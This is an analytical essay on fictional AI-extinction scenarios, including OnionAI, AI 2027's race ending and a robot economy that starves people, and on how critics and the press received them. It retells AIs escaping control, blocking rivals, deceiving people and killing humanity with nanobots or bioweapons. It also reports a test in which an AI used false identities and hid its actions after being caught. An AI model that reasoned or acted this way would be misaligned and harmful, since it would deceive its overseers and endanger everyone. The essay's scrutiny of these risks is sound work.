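In Growiec's other story, an AI called OnionAI wants people to be happy and eventually kills all of them. It escapes after its release in 2030, prevents anyone from training a rival, and announces that everyone should have a dignified and fulfilling life. For about four years it seems to mean this. Crime falls, new cancer drugs arrive, and a well-known pessimist lowers his estimate of the chance of extinction from over 90% to around 30%. The AI also puts microscopic robots into the food supply, and these enter people's blood and treat diseases. At 13:00 UTC on 16 May 2034, it uses them to kill 85% of humanity.

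OnionAI justifies the deaths by arguing that human preferences take no account of people who don't exist, so the dead don't count. It knows that almost everyone condemns killing, but it doesn't consider these deaths killing in the usual sense because they are painless and technically come from natural causes. The survivors have more resources each, and the climate should benefit. OnionAI also gets the energy the dead would have used, and a smaller population is less likely to build a competitor.

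In August 2036, after another jump in ability, the AI reconsiders its goal. It decides that the valuable part of humanity is information, which it has stored on servers, and that human bodies hold back the spread of civilization through space. It then kills everyone who is left, treating the stored record as equal to the people, though nobody will ever run the archive.

Of the misaligned AIs in the table, OnionAI probably has the goal closest to what its makers intended. Kokotajlo thought Agent-3's goals would most likely come from a distorted version of its developers' instructions, so the story covers an important case. Its weak point is that the AI studies thousands of years of human culture and then gets wrong one of the few things nearly everyone agrees on. The mistake is easier to believe if OnionAI also wants energy and security, and reasons its way to conclusions that help it get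 them.

Small differences in what training produces can determine whether anyone survives. On his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander retells Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an AI that comes to prefer artificial conversation partners and kills everyone. In a simpler version, the AI keeps people in cages and makes them talk to it forever.

Two years after the first killing, one of OnionAI's survivors wonders whether they now live in the best of all possible worlds. If Growiec had stopped there, his story would count as one in which humanity survives. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) provides a way to express the difference. If *m*(*t*) is the yearly risk of extinction at time *t* after a takeover, the chance that humanity survives until time *T* is:

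*M*(*T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *m*(*t*) d*t*)

With a constant risk of 1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. It has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk falls towards zero fast enough that its total over all time is finite. In the 2026 deal, Consensus-1 is meant to achieve this by making the agreement permanent. Under OnionAI, the risk jumps whenever the AI becomes smarter and rethinks its goal. The billion people under Agent 002 may be in the same position, since the AI still hasn't decided what kind of world it wants.

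### Starving in a boom

In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintentional omnicide, humanity is killed without anyone planning it and without a moment when AIs seize power. Humanoid robots spread from 2027 as assistants, and people come to see them as friends because they are patient and keep secrets. Developers train many of them to argue that they are sentient. Some countries give them legal rights, and a few elect AI politicians, who are better than human ones at finding compromises and avoiding scandals.

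In one scenario, robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030. They soon do almost all the valuable work and make up most of the world's consumers and voters. Solar panels then earn more than crops on the same land, so owners convert their farms to solar. Food runs short, and in some regions pollution that doesn't affect machines poisons people. Human protesters have neither money nor votes, and the machines kill the violent ones as pests. Within a few years of the farming industry's end, most of the remaining people have starved or died from other side effects.

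RAND's study left out this kind of accident, and the story is a useful reminder that people can lose everything through ordinary markets and elections. But it leaves a large gap, because it doesn't explain why no charity feeds everybody. Doing so would take only a tiny share of what the robot economy produces, the robots have promised to give their earnings to charity, and many of them have human friends.

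Competition could explain this. If every region fears falling behind its neighbours, none may set land aside for food, even if most robots would prefer that people lived. Greenblatt gives a similar reason why AIs that care slightly about people might let them die. People would also find it hard to strike a bargain, because they would have to deal with millions of separate robots and companies instead of two or three powerful AIs. They would need a law protecting farmland, but by then they are a minority of the voters.

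### What the set can't show

People survive in these endings only when a powerful AI is loyal to them or when an AI that has already won chooses to keep some of them. Nearly everyone dies in five of the eight endings in the table, but that proportion doesn't measure how likely extinction is. Critch and Tsimerman set out to describe only futures in which all or almost all humans die. Growiec was writing a warning, and he ends his first story by urging readers to join protests against advanced AI. The 2026 scenario's main author thought its treaty could plausibly have collapsed into a world war, but he wrote the version in which it holds, largely because that was easier to work out.

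The stories aren't independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events of the 2026 scenario, which borrows Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and Greenblatt gave feedback on it. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* and reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Critch and Tsimerman cite *AI 2027*, and Growiec puts a fictional comment from Yudkowsky into his first story. If these writers share a mistaken assumption, for example that AIs will want to expand without limit, it will appear in one story after another and look like independent agreement.

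## How did readers react to the ending?

Readers mostly argued about how likely the race ending is and whether a story this dramatic helps or harms the cause of AI safety. They wrote much less about the world it describes after the killing. Press coverage often led with extinction, and retellings tended to leave out the human-like creatures. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on how the ending itself changes readers' beliefs.

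### Realistic or almost impossible?

In April 2025, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* that the race ending is "the only realistic path presented". He was annoyed that people covering the scenario buried what he saw as the main news, that its authors believed there was a strong chance everyone would be "effectively" dead within six years. His own best guess was the same.

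Harms calls the slowdown ending an exercise in hope. He doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously, because both are used to leading people and would ask for better oversight instead of a different kind of AI. He expects that if one country went back to an older AI, the other would overtake it, and that if both stopped, enthusiasts would take the models to a third country and continue there.

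These are reasons to think that humans would lose control, but they don't show what the AIs would do next. Harms endorses the race ending but expects a noticeably different 2030. He doesn't think an AI as strong as Consensus-1 would need a bioweapon. He expects it to switch to tools more efficient than people, and to domesticate the people who are left or kill them by simpler means when necessary.

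The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, calls it "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He supposes that the plot needs eight critical steps, that each has a 5% chance of happening on schedule, and that they are independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹

Marcus gives each of the plot's eight steps a 5% chance, which makes the chance of the whole plot about 1 in 26 billion. He concludes that an asteroid is far more likely to hit him. But the result depends almost entirely on the 5%, which he calls generous without defending it. At 50% per step, the chance would be 1 in 256. The steps also aren't independent, since an AI that can do AI research makes the next AI more likely. Marcus adds that one late step would delay everything after it, perhaps by decades. If so, his probability is tiny largely because the plot has to happen on schedule, which has little bearing on whether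 humanity survives.

His complaint about missing mechanisms is more persuasive. Each of the story's AIs is far more capable than the last, but he finds no real explanation of how anyone would build them. The ending also depends on AIs having drives, and he argues that training chatbots to follow instructions hasn't given them drives in any deep sense. In 2025 he thought there was only a small chance that reliable AI agents would be advancing AI research by the end of that year. METR's later estimate that AI is speeding up work at Anthropic suggests that such agents arrived somewhat after that, but it doesn't show that they have drives.

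Steven Novella, a neurologist who blogs about science, calls AI 2027 a "sci-fi worst-case scenario" in *The AI 2027 Scenario* (2026) and doesn't think it likely. But he finds each of its basic elements plausible, especially that companies and countries would press ahead to avoid falling behind. He isn't much impressed by criticism of the dates, and asks whether adding 20 years would make readers feel much better.

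Novella treats the scenario as one possibility among many. He worries mainly that building any autonomous AI smarter than people is a gamble, because people can no longer predict what it will do.

### Too wild or too tame?

Marcus thinks the story is powerful because of its style. With help from the novelist Ewan Morrison, he identifies techniques such as cutting from technical questions to scenes with the president just when readers might ask how the next AI works. He admires the story as a thriller and suggests that Netflix buy the rights.

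Other readers thought the last part wasn't strange enough. One LessWrong user thought that life stays too normal, as if the authors had preferred a respectable ending to an accurate one, and that the story read more and more like fan fiction as superintelligence approached. One of the authors agreed that life stays too normal. He expected the arrival of superintelligence to be crazy in many ways that the team couldn't include because nobody has imagined them. He thought they could have warned readers about this more clearly.

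Both complaints may be right. The creatures in their offices are odd enough to seem like science fiction, but they are one invented detail in a world that would probably contain thousands just as odd. Leaving them out would have made the ending sound more sober without making it more accurate.

In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science fiction writer, objects that extinction scenarios often have tens of thousands of words on how an AI becomes superintelligent and misaligned, but only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. His main example is *AI 2027*. He would reverse the proportions, because he has always assumed that superintelligence is possible and finds the extinction much harder to believe.

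Kaveh thinks such scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough AI can hack. An AI would still have to move enormous amounts of material, and it would have to prepare a worldwide attack without anyone noticing. This resembles Buterin's criticism of the bioweapon plan. Kaveh is right about the proportions, but the charge that supply chains appear overnight in these scenarios doesn't quite fit *AI 2027*. Its robots take about two years to build their economy, and governments give them the land.

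The essay *Deus Ex Machina* raises another objection, a moral one. It argues that a superintelligence might value life, patience and stillness, and that one as contemptuous of life and beauty as the AIs in the story would be "subhuman". This treats "superhuman" as praise for the AI's whole character, but the scenario uses the word for ability, and someone can be brilliant at research while caring about very little else. The essay also imagines an AI that falls into a kind of madness and juggles symbols forever for its own pleasure, which is fairly close to what Agent-4 does with the Earth.

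### A thriller about China

One critic on LessWrong argued that the techno-thriller material obscures the safety message. The arms race drives most of the plot, so readers come away with a warning about China instead of one about misaligned AI. Chinese AIs in the story are always misaligned, while an American one might turn out well, so making AI safe looks like the same goal as making sure America wins. The critic even read the scenario as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, partly because the government in the slowdown ending shuts down OpenBrain's American rivals and sells OpenBrain most of their computing power.

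The critic cited as evidence an interview in which JD Vance, the American vice president, told Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

Another LessWrong user published a point-by-point reply, arguing that the endings differ because of what the United States does, since China keeps racing and gets a misaligned AI in both. If China had slowed down and aligned its AI while the United States raced, the user argued, the American AI would still have destroyed the world, or perhaps sold the Earth to China's government. In the user's view, the outcome depends on whether the first superintelligence is aligned, regardless of who builds it.

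The reply summarizes the plot correctly but doesn't address the critic's main criticism, which was about what readers remember. The user who wrote the reply admitted to not knowing how to rewrite the scenario so that nobody could miss the point.

Vance's fear doesn't match either ending. The race ending leaves no Chinese government to enslave anyone, and in the slowdown ending China's own AI helps overthrow its leaders. Still, another participant found his answer encouraging. American officials had seen new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, so the participant considered it progress that the vice president didn't dismiss a pause outright. His answer is weak evidence either way, because nobody knows what he would have said before reading the scenario.

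Marcus also worries that the story speeds up the race it warns against. If superintelligence seems imminent, AI companies can raise more money, and hawks in both countries have a reason to spend more. He would prefer an international research effort on AI safety, and he complains that the scenario never considers working with China. Harms discusses the similar worry that predicting a race might help cause it. He thinks forecasters should describe the future they expect, and that people will stop racing only if enough of them understand why racing is a bad strategy.

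### Corgis, brain scans and the last line

Readers said little about the strangest parts of the ending. In long online discussions with the scenario's writers, they argued instead about whether chatbots would stop making things up, whether an AI could be extremely persuasive, and whether to bet against Nvidia's shares. One joked that anyone betting on extinction would need the other party to still respect property rights afterwards.

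Harms is one of the few readers who discussed the comparison with corgis and wolves. In his essay for MIRI, he calls it evocative but thinks it "probably doesn't go far enough". In his version, unlike the story's, the AIs domesticate people who are already alive. It would then be unclear whether those people had survived, which may be why he writes "effectively dead".

Marcus quotes the passage about the creatures and returns to it several times as an example of how far-fetched the story is. His version differs from the original. He calls the offices "glorified cages" and lists AIs choosing to enslave humans among the things that would have to happen, although the AIs in the race ending don't do this. He also mentions a "bloodless coup", a phrase that seems to come from the slowdown ending, where it refers to the fall of China's government.

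Readers paid even less attention to the brain scans. The suggestion in the notes that arguably only a few people have died seems to have provoked no debate, though it would change the ending's meaning if true. People quoted the last line, about a glorious future that doesn't include us, but treated it as a grim flourish and didn't ask whether that future might be good for the AIs.

This lack of interest is understandable, since the creatures and the scans get about a sentence each near the end of a very long text. Readers who reject the scenario's earlier steps have no reason to care what happens in 2035, and those who accept them have more urgent worries.

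### How the ending reached the public

Douthat's interview brought the ending to readers of The New York Times under a headline that called Kokotajlo the "herald of the apocalypse". Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context’s First Two Videos*, reports that the 80,000 Hours video had 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of watch time, and the team later announced that it had passed 10 million views. The retrospective's figures average about nine and a half minutes per view, so many viewers of this long video probably stopped before the end of the story.

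The makers chose a story for their first video because they thought strangers would watch one even if they didn't yet trust the makers. A commenter suspected the opposite, that a specific set of predictions requires more trust than an abstract argument with its assumptions laid out. Another viewer, who had already read *AI 2027*, found the video more emotional.

Harms complained about buried news, but the headlines that followed put it up front. In July 2025, Cityview's *We will all be dead by 2030* (2025) presented the scenario to readers in Iowa. The columnist, Douglas Burns, called the scenario the most frightening document he had read since Annie Jacobsen's book on nuclear war. The Week's *Will 2027 be the year of the AI apocalypse?* has the wrong year, since people in the story live until 2030. A year after Burns's column, the Czech news site Novinky.cz reported on Kokotajlo's newer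 and more optimistic vision in *AI povede k vyhynutí lidstva, varoval odborník* (2026), but the headline starts with AI leading to humanity's extinction and only then mentions his plan to prevent it.

Longer retellings kept different parts of the ending:

| Retelling | The killing | Date | Creatures | Brain scans | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityview | Quotes the method in detail | Mid-2030 | Left out | Kept | Describes the second ending, but not the authors' doubts about dates |
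| Marcus | Mentions it without the method | 2035, for the world afterwards | Kept | Kept | Notes that the authors' own forecasts allow for much later dates |
| *The AI 2027 Scenario* | A biological agent | By the mid-2030s | Left out | Left out | Treats the story as one possibility |

All three include the killing. Burns and Novella had good reason to leave out the creatures, which are hard to explain in a short article and make the story sound less serious. But without the creatures, the AIs seem to want only knowledge and expansion, and readers miss the clearest sign that the AIs' goals came from training.

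It did more damage when readers missed the scenario's uncertainty about timing. Harms had predicted that people would later call the scenario too fast, because a smooth story leaves out the wars, scandals and new laws that slow things down. When Kokotajlo's forecast moved later, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, felt misled. On 22 November 2025 the AI Futures Project added a note at the top of the scenario "to prevent misunderstandings", saying that the authors didn't know exactly when human-level AI would arrive. Their forecasts have since moved earlier again, so the delay may turn out to be short.

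### After the incidents of 2026

The scenario returned to the news in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then for two months at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explained the dispute and gave the Hugging Face hack as an example of what worries people like Coxon and Hubinger.

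The Argentine newspaper Perfil used *AI 2027* to explain what Coxon feared. Its article is headlined *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* ("What the day AI kills us would be like"), but the text is more careful than many earlier articles. It says that *AI 2027* doesn't claim this will happen and that there is no fixed date for humanity's disappearance.

Journalists also began asking how the killing would work. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Larsen says he can easily imagine a smarter AI tricking a person into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus involves so many delicate steps that the attempt would probably fail. They seem to have different AIs in mind. Larsen is talking about something like today's systems, but smarter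 and with worse intentions, whereas Consensus-1 has its own laboratories and doesn't need to trick people into working for it.

Heidy Khlaaf, the chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected more broadly, telling Scripps that scientific claims must be falsifiable or they become like religious arguments. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* similarly compares talk of a godlike machine arriving in 2027 to end-times prophecy. That resemblance alone doesn't make a forecast wrong, but Khlaaf's test is fair. The early part of *AI 2027* is much easier to falsify than the ending, which depends on an AI that looks trustworthy until it strikes.

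Some readers thought the year's incidents answered the sceptics. One commented on Marcus's 2025 article with a news report about tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. In one test, an AI used false identities to get people to approve its code and, after humans caught it, tried to hide what it had done. The testers had removed its usual safeguards. Such cases make the deception in the middle of the story more believable, but they have little bearing on whether AIs that had already won would kill everyone.

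### Do such stories change minds?

The nearest evidence comes from experiments with other stories. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments, one about satellites and the other about science funding, in which participants worked with an AI to imagine themselves living through a long-term risk. The risk felt closer to them than to people who had read an expert's scenario, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Compared with people who had written about an unrelated topic, the differences were 0.80 and 0.90.

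*AI 2027* is more like the expert's scenario than the personal simulation. Subtracting one set of figures from the other gives a rough effect for the expert's scenario alone:

0.80 − 0.36 = 0.44

0.90 − 0.38 = 0.52

These effects are moderate, so an ordinary written scenario can probably make a distant risk feel noticeably nearer. The personal simulations affected people's policy attitudes less reliably. So a reader might finish the race ending feeling that extinction is close without changing their mind about what governments should do.

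A scenario's date may matter less to readers than the argument over 2027 suggests. In March 2024, researchers told three groups of Americans that AI able to threaten their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and gave a fourth group no date. According to UC Merced, people given an imminent date were not significantly more alarmed than those given a distant one. But losing a job is much milder than extinction, and the descriptions were short and had none of the drama of *AI 2027*.

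*Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot that reported larger effects, but the evidence is weaker. After people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic AI risks, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. They were judging their own change of mind immediately after reading material meant to produce it, so some may have given the answer they thought was wanted. The figures also don't show whether the concern lasted.

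One experiment is relevant to the fear that stories about an arms race make cooperation seem hopeless. A researcher asked 42 people from a LessWrong chat group how likely four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China were. About half first imagined being the American president and learning that China had made a breakthrough in AI. The results weakly suggest that imagining this crisis made people expect more cooperation, but the sample was small and came entirely from a community that already thinks a lot about AI risk.
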